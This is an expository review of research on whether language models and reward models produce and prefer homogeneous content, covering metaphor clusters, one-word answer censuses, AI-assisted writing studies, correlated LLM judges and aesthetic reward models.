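In the most famous result, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 model-written metaphors about time on a two-dimensional chart and saw two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. They warn that a user who combines several models may therefore gain little variety. They don't claim to know the cause, but list pretraining data, alignment and contamination with other models' text among the possibilities.

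### What the critics refuted

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three parts of this case. Jiang and colleagues shared the original answers from 43 of the models, and Schaeffer's team collected new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Schaeffer and colleagues began with the two clusters. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and in the new data a two-dimensional chart kept only 25 to 41% of the variation, so separate groups can overlap on the chart. They therefore had a language model read each answer and note what the answer compared time to, which could be more than one thing.

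| Image for time | Original answers (2,150) | New answers (750) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The answers contain one dominant image and many rare ones, not the two clusters described. The weaver was not even the second most common image in either set. But this hardly makes the models look more varied. Many of the rare images came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the new answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river. The whole set was about as varied as a set of 1.86 equally common images, which is slightly less varied than two equal clusters would be.

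Time was also a favorable example for the original argument. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, including love, silence and the internet, and individual models repeated themselves more about time than about any of them.

Their second criticism is about the baseline. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, a language and usually a length, so they will be far more similar than answers to unrelated prompts even if they have no idea in common. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% were above 0.8, depending on how the team judged which ideas were different. So a similarity above 0.8 doesn't establish that two answers express the same idea.

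The 61% that Jiang and colleagues reported is still two to three times as high as those figures, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this remaining effect is real. The ratio is only approximate because the 61% appears to be based on averages over a model's 50 answers, while the 20 to 32% is based on individual pairs. The fairer baseline could also be too strict, because it uses answers written by models. If all models share a style, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the sameness.

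The count of eight models also lacks a proper baseline. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would include about 22 of the 25 models. If the models were fully distinct, the count would be one. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers with different styles.

The third criticism concerns remedies. Jiang and colleagues originally inferred from the failure of min-p sampling that developers would have to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence about other ways of using a model, and that the human evaluations behind min-p never showed that it increases variety. They then reworded the metaphor prompt in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Every rewording raised variety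 as measured by embeddings. Under the most effective ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the team didn't check whether the metaphors were any good. Their results therefore show that prompting can change the measurements, but not that it gives users more good ideas.

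The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts some of its critics' points. It describes the unrelated prompts as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline, and it treats training as one part of the remedy, alongside methods for using finished models.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not settled whether the hivemind exists, mainly because they lack human answers to the same prompts. People might also compare time to a river very often, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that most came from chatbots. They did reproduce the original measurement of repetition with newer models, finding an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers. The dispute is therefore about what the similarity means and how much of it is excessive.

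### One word at a time

One-word answers avoid the problems with embeddings, because two answers either match or they don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave models prompts such as "Name a tree" and told them to reply in one word. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models. The October version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight attempts at each.

"Oak" made up 95% of answers about trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools, "rose" 92% for flowers and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. The most common word accounted for 58% in the median category, and for virtues the most common answer, "honesty", reached only 23%. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of answers were "serendipity".

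The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement. When Parikh removed it and counted the first tree named in each longer reply, oak still led with 95%. The models also don't just choose the most common words. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in ordinary frequency among the 122 words the models picked.

The census also includes the human comparison that the hivemind study lacked. Psychologists had asked American undergraduates to list members of categories, 20 of which match the census. When only the first item on each student's list is counted, the most popular answer in each category accounted for an average of 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of the students said "oak" first. For fruit, 14% of them said "orange" first, while it appeared in 3 of 828 model answers.

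This comparison could be unfair, because each person answered once and each model eight times. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The models' votes were about as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, and the people's as an even split among 8.9. This large gap is harder to attribute to the measure than the gaps in embedding similarity are.

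The comparison is still limited because the students were making long lists around 2004, not choosing a single word, and were all young Americans. A broader group of people would probably vary more, which would widen the gap between people and models. The models varied more than the students in one category, countries, where 66% of the students named the United States while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. Models have no home country, so a dominant human answer won't always carry over to them.

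*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second comparison with people that had a similar result. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A typical chatbot scored about as well as a typical person, or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

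Models' second choices are also similar. When a model in the census named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. Asking for something unusual mostly produced a new common answer. In the earlier group of 44 models, when the prompt asked for an unusual fruit, 44% of answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. This result is a check on the rewording experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues because it shows that a prompt can move models away from their usual answer without making their answers much more varied.

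The 105 models did not all conform equally. Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which is roughly

$$-\log_2(\text{share of the other models' answers that match it})$$

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and 3 bits if an eighth do. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30. Assistants from the large American companies averaged 1.54, while models that hobbyists and small companies tuned to have a persona averaged 2.50.

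Some models seemed unusual only because their answers were less predictable. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 at the normal temperature, but when Parikh set the temperature to zero, so that the model gave its most likely answer, its score fell to 0.94, the most conventional of all. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while most models say cheddar, so its answers were consistent but different from the others'. Fable 5 would therefore be the better choice for a second opinion, though WizardLM-2 would give more variety across repeated answers.

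### Similar content in different words

The census collected single-word answers, so it can't show whether models also write in similar styles. Qiu and colleagues studied longer answers, using 25 measures of content and form to compare how 18 models responded to 279 open-ended prompts. As before, a normalized score of 1 means that switching models adds no variety, and 0 means that two models' answers differ as much as random answers.

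| What is compared | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 |
| Information, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.33 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Type of opening | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues describe this as models saying "similar things in different words". A user who switches assistants will mostly get the same points with a different greeting and layout.

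The very low scores for openings and closings can be misleading. A model that tends to begin with a compliment will do so whatever the subject, so two models' openings differ about as much on the same prompt as on different prompts, which puts the score close to 0. The raw figures are easier to interpret. Two answers from the same model had different types of opening about 7% of the time, compared with about 32% for two answers from different models. So models do have recognizable habits, but different models still usually use the same type of opening.

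The team also compared 15 open models from five families, with one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed individual models becoming more repetitive, and 14 of 21 showed different models becoming less alike. The distance between models shrank by 10% when measured with embeddings but grew by nearly the same proportion when measured sentence by sentence. The models became more alike in their use of lists but much less alike in how they ended their answers.

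These were mostly small models, and their sizes changed between releases, so the trend may not hold for the leading commercial systems. Parikh found no general trend in those systems. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional one-word answers over time, but several recent Claude models moved away from the consensus. The overall decline was no longer statistically significant once Parikh compared only models of similar size. Both studies give reason to doubt that all chatbots are steadily becoming more alike, though there is stronger evidence that each model repeats itself.

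### Essays written with a base model and a trained one

Similar chatbots don't necessarily make people's writing similar, because people can reject or rewrite what a model suggests. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with 38 experienced freelance writers and ten topics from a *New York Times* series for students, such as which things students learn at school matter most. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics, one without help, one with the base version of GPT-3, and one with a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. This produced 300 essays, with ten on each topic in each condition.

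Pressing a key brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to use any. With both models, they accepted a suggestion about 70% of the times they asked. The model contributed 36% of the text in essays written with GPT-3 and 32% in those written with InstructGPT.

Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much these overlapped with those of other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 without help, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase was statistically significant, and it was small, at about 8%. With one way of grouping similar points, 94% of the key points were unique in the unaided essays, 93% in those written with GPT-3 and 88% in those written with InstructGPT.

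The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate what people wrote from what the models wrote. The extra similarity was in the models' text. The five suggestions that InstructGPT offered at once overlapped nearly twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11), and the points it contributed were more alike from essay to essay. The writers' own sentences didn't become more repetitive with either model. In this experiment, people's writing became more alike because they added similar text from the model, and they showed no sign of having begun to think like it.

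This is the only study in this group that compares a base model with a preference-trained one, and its result is what critics of preference training would predict. But the evidence is modest. The test treats the essays' scores as independent, although each comparison between two essays counts toward both scores, so the result may be less certain than it looks. InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, and the two models may have come from different base models. The experiment shows that InstructGPT made essays more alike and the base model did not, but it does not show that any one stage of training caused the difference.

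Both systems were also used in an older way, to continue the writer's text a little at a time. A person who asks a current chatbot for a complete draft makes far fewer of the decisions, so the effect could be larger.

### Polishing other people's prose

Many people write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, simulated this with 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science texts, all written before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase each text or correct its grammar. They scored the complexity of the writing in every text and measured the variance of the scores. The variance falls if some of the originals are plain and others dense, but the rewrites are all moderately complex.

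According to the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, rewriting reduced the variance by 21 to 50%, while the meaning of the texts hardly changed. The results were less uniform than that range suggests across the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main comparison. Ten showed a significant fall, the smallest about 18%. One showed a fall that could be due to chance. In the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific texts, the variance rose by 23%. Overall, rewriting clearly tended to reduce the variance, but the effect depended partly on the model and what the user asked for.

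The rewritten texts also shifted in a particular direction. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict facts about writers, such as age group and political party, from their writing. The classifiers did worse on the rewritten versions, and more often misclassified writers as older, male and Democratic. Polishing seems to have moved everyone toward one kind of voice, since the mistakes should have been more evenly spread if it had only blurred the differences between writers.

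Most of the study's 880,000 texts belong to a separate analysis of writing published from 2018 onward, which covers about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts. In all three groups, the trend in the variance of complexity shifted downward after ChatGPT's release. The share of text that a detector attributed to AI helped to predict later falls in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. Variance among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, so something else was also making them more uniform. The 21 to 50% figure comes only from the rewriting experiment and doesn't estimate how much writing in general has narrowed.

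In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) averaged 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect size as *d* = 0.334, meaning the AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would show more similarity than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect is small and did not appear to result from journals' preference for publishing positive findings.

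The effect was larger when people had to generate ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transportation, than in very open-ended exercises like listing uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found hints that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. That would conflict with Padmakumar and He's keystroke evidence, which showed no effect on the writers' own text, although their experiment didn't follow anyone over time. Dolan reports that the findings on persistence and on real-world use each rest on only a few studies.

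A small average homogenizing effect can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a few models. It can also occur while individual work improves.

### Why finished products cannot isolate preference training

Comparisons of the leading chatbots lack a control group for preference training, because nearly all the chatbots have had some form of it. They have also learned from overlapping collections of web text, imitated example answers that often came from other chatbots, and received hidden instructions from the companies that run them. Any of these could make their answers alike.

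Reasoning is one of the other influences on how conventional a model's answers are. For the census, Parikh tested 25 models that can answer either directly or after a stage of reasoning. They averaged 1.54 bits of surprisal with their usual reasoning settings and 2.10 with reasoning switched off, so their answers were more conventional when they reasoned. If a chatbot seems to have become duller, a change in its settings may be the cause.

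Pretraining is another plausible cause. In more than half of the categories in Parikh's tests of open models, base models already favored the answer that most finished chatbots give. Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest shift toward the consensus, which is consistent with the stage-by-stage experiments. If all base models learn from similar text that oaks are the typical tree, the chatbots built from them can agree on oaks even if their developers' raters have nothing in common.

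Comparing two products with a shared origin removes some of these differences. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but the first scored 1.61 bits in the census and the second 3.23, one of the highest scores. So later training can make a model much more or much less conventional. However, V3.2 had both additional training on text and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

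Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO. This is direct evidence that preference training can make two models more similar to each other, not just make each one more repetitive. But both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which may have used similar preference data for both. Models from two companies with different raters might converge less.

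Developers' priorities can also affect a model's prose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this in January 2026, after users complained that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he told a meeting of developers that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing for another.

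Altman was explaining why the prose was poor, not why it was uniform, and he offered no measurements. Still, his account is a real alternative to the usual complaint that developers train too hard on what raters like. It suggests that OpenAI gave too little attention to what readers like because it was concentrating on tasks where success means working code or a correct answer. More preference training on prose would make the problem worse if raters' tastes are the cause, but might help if the cause is neglect. Comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5 can't decide between these explanations, because the two models differ in much more than how much preference training they had on prose.

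## Whether models' judgments of quality converge

Training may narrow what models write without narrowing what they prefer when they judge. In an experiment that tested the same models as writers and as judges, training made their stories more predictable but hardly changed how strongly they favored predictable stories. Fully trained models still share some preferences as judges, and in several studies they disagreed with human readers about creative work. The clearest sign that preference training narrows judgment comes from models that score images.

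Model judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. Given two stories, ten judges could all pick the one that most readers like less. Averaging several judges' scores can bring a developer closer to readers' tastes if the judges make different mistakes, but it doesn't help if they all make the same one. Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, use model judges to score answers during training, so a shared mistake can carry over into the next model's writing.

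### The same models as writers and as judges

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models with public copies from each stage of training. Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

They scored each story by its average surprise per token, which is high when a reader model assigns the tokens low probability. They first compared the training stages using the other family's base model as the reader, so that no model scored its own writing. OLMo-2's stories became 9.2% less surprising per token after SFT, and Zephyr's became 24.9% less surprising. DPO did not lower surprise further, which fits the finding that much of the variety in meaning disappears at SFT. A second comparison used each family's own base and final models as readers. Switching from OLMo-2's base model to its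 final model lowered surprise much more for the DPO stories than for the SFT stories, although neither reader had written either set. This suggests that DPO still moved the writing toward the family's own style.

Every copy then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so each judge instead completed a sentence that began "The more creative response is Response". The researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They repeated the test with "better" in place of "creative". They then measured how much a story's chance of winning depended on its surprise score, after adjusting for length. For this step, the score came from the base model of the story's own family, so the base models scored some of their own stories.

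| Model | Surprise of its stories, compared with base | Points a story gains per unit of surprise ("better") | Picks a story over its scrambled copy ("better") | Picks a story over its scrambled copy ("creative") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | n/a | −5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −6.9 | 98% | 48% |
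| Zephyr base | n/a | +2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +7.6 | 98% | 40% |

A negative number in the third column means the judge leans toward the more predictable story. OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly that way. The stories in a typical pair differed by 0.4 units, which gave the more predictable one an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points before training and 2.8 points after. Zephyr started with almost no lean and finished with a slight one toward the less predictable story, but that final lean disappeared when the researchers took the surprise scores from the judge's own base model, which had written none of the stories.

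Ten prompts are too few for precise estimates, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how large a shift they could have missed. The 95% upper bound on any growth in the preference for predictable stories was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Both bounds are small, but OLMo-2's original preference could have roughly doubled without the experiment detecting it.

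Another problem is that each pair matched stories from two different training stages. Later stories are more predictable and may also be better written, so a judge that had only learned to recognize good writing would seem to prefer predictable writing. When the researchers adjusted for stage, the lean in OLMo-2's trained judges almost disappeared. They therefore don't claim to know which way the judges lean, and report only that they found no sign of training pushing the judges toward predictable writing.

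A cleaner test would use pairs of equally good stories from one model that differ only in predictability. The two researchers tried to produce some with Zephyr. Asking for an improbable story didn't yield one. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did, but some of the results were incoherent, including a story in which a river appears on a map and is missing from it a line later. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. No model judged these pairs, but the result agrees with what professional writers found in models' fiction. They found that unusual wording is often bad, so a judge that marks it down may be right.

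### Judges that prefer scrambled stories

The last two columns of the table come from a test of basic competence, in which judges compared stories with copies whose words had been shuffled. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and all five trained judges failed.

OLMo-2's trained judges and Zephyr's DPO model mostly answered "A" regardless of which text came first. Zephyr's SFT model, by contrast, chose the story with shuffled words 87% of the time, with nearly all of its probability on the two possible answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it chose the shuffled story because it takes "creative" to mean unusual. One would expect a judge with conventional tastes to prefer the unshuffled story.

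On real stories, the trained judges' answers to the creativity question still varied sensibly enough to analyze, but they depended more on factors unrelated to creativity. Reversing the order of a pair of stories changed the OLMo-2 base model's probabilities by 15 points on average and the final model's by 37. For Zephyr, the figure rose from 15 to 21. Both families also became more likely to rate longer stories as more creative. Length also mattered more after training when the question was which story was better, but Zephyr moved further toward long stories while OLMo-2 moved toward short ones.

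These results may not carry over to a leading commercial model, which would probably not prefer scrambled text. The stories were capped at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended mid-sentence, which complicates the findings on length. The second version of the sentence mistakenly read "The more better response", but the two SFT judges also passed when the researchers corrected the grammar.

### Disagreement with human readers

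A judge can be perfectly consistent and still choose what readers dislike. On *WritingPreferenceBench*, the set of matched creative texts from *Beyond Correctness*, fourteen language models acting as judges scored 53.9%, barely above the 52.7% scored by standard reward models.

The annotators graded every text from 0 to 3. In a typical English pair, the winner had a 3, for genuine creativity, and the loser had a 2, for competent but predictable writing. A judge with a strong taste for the predictable would therefore score well below 50%. An average near 50% suggests either indifference or different tastes that cancel out.

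The individual scores suggest that the models have different tastes. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, agreed with the annotators on 68.7% of the English pairs. OpenAI's o3 agreed on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs. Guessing would almost always produce agreement between 46% and 54%, so o3 had a mild but consistent preference for texts that the annotators had marked down.

Scores also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of pairs of English poems and 35% of pairs of English scripts. The percentages imply only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts, so the gap is less dramatic than it looks. But 13 of the 14 judges fell below 50% on the scripts, and three of them matched the annotators on just 4 of the 23 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance. The judges seem to have shared a preference about scripts that the annotators didn't, although with so few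 pairs it is hard to tell which group's taste was unusual.

One reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* credits the reasoning, but two other reward models of the same type scored only 50 to 63%, and o3 reasons too. The result does show that people's choices in these pairs were predictable, so random taste can't explain the other models' failure. The 52.7% average for standard reward models is somewhat uncertain because two of the four have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, and one of those two was built for mathematics.

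*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found a stronger bias in judgments of short stories. In the study, 115 people rated 100 human stories from a Reddit forum and 100 stories by five leading models. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference small enough to be chance. Llama 3.3 70B, the model used as a judge, gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every model's story a 5, and it also gave all the models' stories full marks for originality and value.

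Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. If the bias is real, it favors a style shared by assistants from different companies, which is closer to what critics mean by homogenized taste. Among the human stories, the judge's ranking for creativity correlated only weakly with the readers' (0.23), and its ranking for surprise didn't correlate at all (0.01). The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with how detailed a story was, while the readers' correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, surprise and value.

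Two features of the study probably exaggerate the gap. Each story had only about two human ratings, and averages that noisy would correlate poorly with any judge. Also, 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian, and Gemini had translated the human stories. Some readers may therefore have been rating Gemini's prose, which would hide differences in style between the two groups of stories. The readers also gave slightly higher ratings to text that was more predictable to a model, so this preference isn't unique to models.

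Other comparisons are more favorable to model judges. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement were lower on open-ended tasks, as one would expect if those tasks were matters of taste. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that in 43 of 60 comparisons, GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two research proposals was more original. Judging a research proposal isn't much like judging a story, but these results make it hard to argue that models are generally unable to judge originality.

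### How many opinions a panel holds

Recent models agree fairly well when judging creative work. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares the ratings that several GPT models and a Gemini model gave to 950 creative responses. Their agreement was 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When comparing responses for quality, two models preferred opposite responses only 3 to 8% of the time, though ties partly explain this low rate.

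The model judges agreed less, at 0.39, on how diverse a set of ten responses was. Gemini rated diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the GPT models on a five-point scale. A researcher who uses one model to measure the variety of another's writing could therefore get quite a different answer by switching judges.

This kind of agreement is fine if some responses are simply better, but it's a problem when judges make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items labeled by 100 people each. The judges' mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. On preference pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and mixing model families, prompt styles or training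 seeds did not get rid of the shared errors.

A fairly small overlap can have this effect. If *n* judges have errors that correlate at ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges. Adding more judges helps little, because the equivalent number can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which here is five. A unanimous panel of model judges is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it appears. These figures don't show that models are unusually alike, since the same would be true of ten people with similar backgrounds.

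### Music videos, songs and baby names

How much models agree about pop music depends on whether they judge video or audio. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had models rank the work of 14 K-pop girl groups by comparing two items at a time. Twenty-eight versions of vision models compared 278 music videos without sound, and six versions of audio models compared 373 songs.

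They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Depending on the group, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for the videos and from 0.14 to 0.43 for the songs. The difference is larger after accounting for chance, because random rankings give an average W of about 0.17 with six judges, the number of audio models, but only about 0.04 with 28, the number of vision models. For a few of the groups, the audio models agreed no more than chance would predict. The vision models' rankings were almost unrelated to the audio models' rankings of the same songs.

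These results do not establish that models share a taste in video but not in music. Many of the 28 vision models are the same model at different sizes or with reasoning on or off, which raises the agreement, though models from different families also agreed substantially. The vision models were all prompted to consider choreography, camera work, styling and editing, and they may simply have recognized the more expensive productions. The audio models may just be bad at hearing what makes one song better than another.

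Wang and colleagues had no human rankings, but they compared the vision models' combined ranking with YouTube views about a week after release. For the group aespa, the correlation was 0.66. The correlations for IVE and TWICE were weaker, and neither was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Views also depend on fame and marketing, so they are weak evidence of whether fans like the same videos for the same reasons.

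Production quality can't explain agreement about items that have hardly any quality to judge. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models from four developers to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. They used 200 pairs of each kind, in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question.

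All five models favored the larger number, in 70 to 79% of comparisons. Names that were more common among babies born in 2020 won 65 to 75% of the time, while names that were more common in 1960 won 34 to 42%. Most of the models also favored names that begin with a vowel. The preference in the study's title, for soft sounds like those in "bouba" over hard ones like those in "kiki", was weaker.

The wording of the question made a surprising difference. When asked which name it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name it was shown first 82% of the time. In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues checked whether the choices fit a single ranking from best to worst. When the question was which number the model would "personally fancy", a third of the choices contradicted the best-fitting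 ranking. But when they took a majority vote across all 50 wordings, only 7% of the choices between names were inconsistent. There seems to be a stable preference that any one wording measures poorly.

Shared preferences like these could matter a lot if millions of parents ask for advice. But they don't necessarily differ from users' preferences, since parents in 2020 evidently liked that year's popular names too. As with the K-pop rankings, the comparison included no base models, so the preferences could come from pretraining.

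### Pictures that are supposed to look wrong

Image models allow a more direct comparison. Developers often train image generators to score highly on aesthetic reward models. Several of these reward models began as CLIP or BLIP, which had learned only to match pictures with text, so any difference between a reward model and its starting point should reflect what it learned from preference data.

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user wants a picture that most people would find unattractive. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add requests for effects such as poor lighting, warped lines or objects that dissolve into smudges. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version. The reward models then chose which of the two better fit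 the altered caption. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its ratings agreed closely with people's in a separate check.

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 97% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and HPSv2.1 are all built on CLIP or BLIP, and all four did worse than either. Complicated captions can't explain this, since the older, simpler models handled them. HPSv3 did worse than chance, so it usually scored the prettier picture above the one the caption described. The losses varied a lot, though, and PickScore was only six points below CLIP.

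The same thing happened with facial expressions. Guo and colleagues made pictures of happy people and edited the faces to look angry, afraid or sad, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. When the prompt specified anger, BLIP chose the angry picture 96% of the time and HPSv3 chose it 19% of the time. HPSv3 did better with fear (32%) and sadness (44%), but it still usually chose the happy face.

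They also tested real photographs and paintings. For 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, they generated a clean picture of the same subject and had HPSv3 score both against a description of the original. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank them tenth out of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

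One defense of the reward models is that they do what their developers intended, which is to predict what most people like. Most people who ask for a picture of a kitchen don't want it smeared. Guo and colleagues accept this and say they object to the goal itself. The defense is stronger for a vague prompt than for an explicit one. A user who asks for an angry face has already said what they want, and a reward model that scores a smiling face higher is not calibrated to that user.

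These preferences can carry over into what generators make. When DanceFlux, a version of the Flux image generator trained partly on HPSv2.1 scores, was given the altered captions, about 64% of its pictures fit them no better than its ordinary pictures did. It could draw happy faces on request but mostly failed at angry, frightened and sad ones. The choice of reward matters here too. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore made more conventionally attractive pictures but did not fail significantly more often than the model it started from. The best performer in the Flux family was a version that the company Krea had tuned to its own team's taste.

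### Narrower or less reliable

Post-training can narrow the range of a model's scores while improving its judgment. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Sato, Kim and colleagues had four small models rate translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, before and after post-training. The base models' scores were fairly spread out, but after post-training they bunched around 8, even for sets of translations that people had rated very differently. The scores' correlation with human ratings still rose in 32 of the 40 reported comparisons.

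The wider spread of the base models' scores was probably mostly noise, because base models often don't use the rating scale as intended. Extreme bunching did do harm, though. On English-to-German translations, one model gave nearly everything the same score, and its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Of the remedies Sato and colleagues tried, changing the range of the scale worked best, which suggests that the judges could detect differences that their scores didn't show. Llama's perfect fives for the short stories may partly reflect the same problem.

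Together, the translation study and the story experiment give reason to doubt that preference training simply narrows a language model's taste. The translation study is limited evidence, because it treats all of post-training as one step and because translation has better and worse answers where fiction often doesn't. The trained judges were better than base models at some things and worse at others. Many of their faults concerned order, wording or the rating scale, which makes a judge unreliable but not conventional. A developer can reduce some of these faults by showing each pair in both orders, asking the question several ways and checking that the judge can recognize nonsense.

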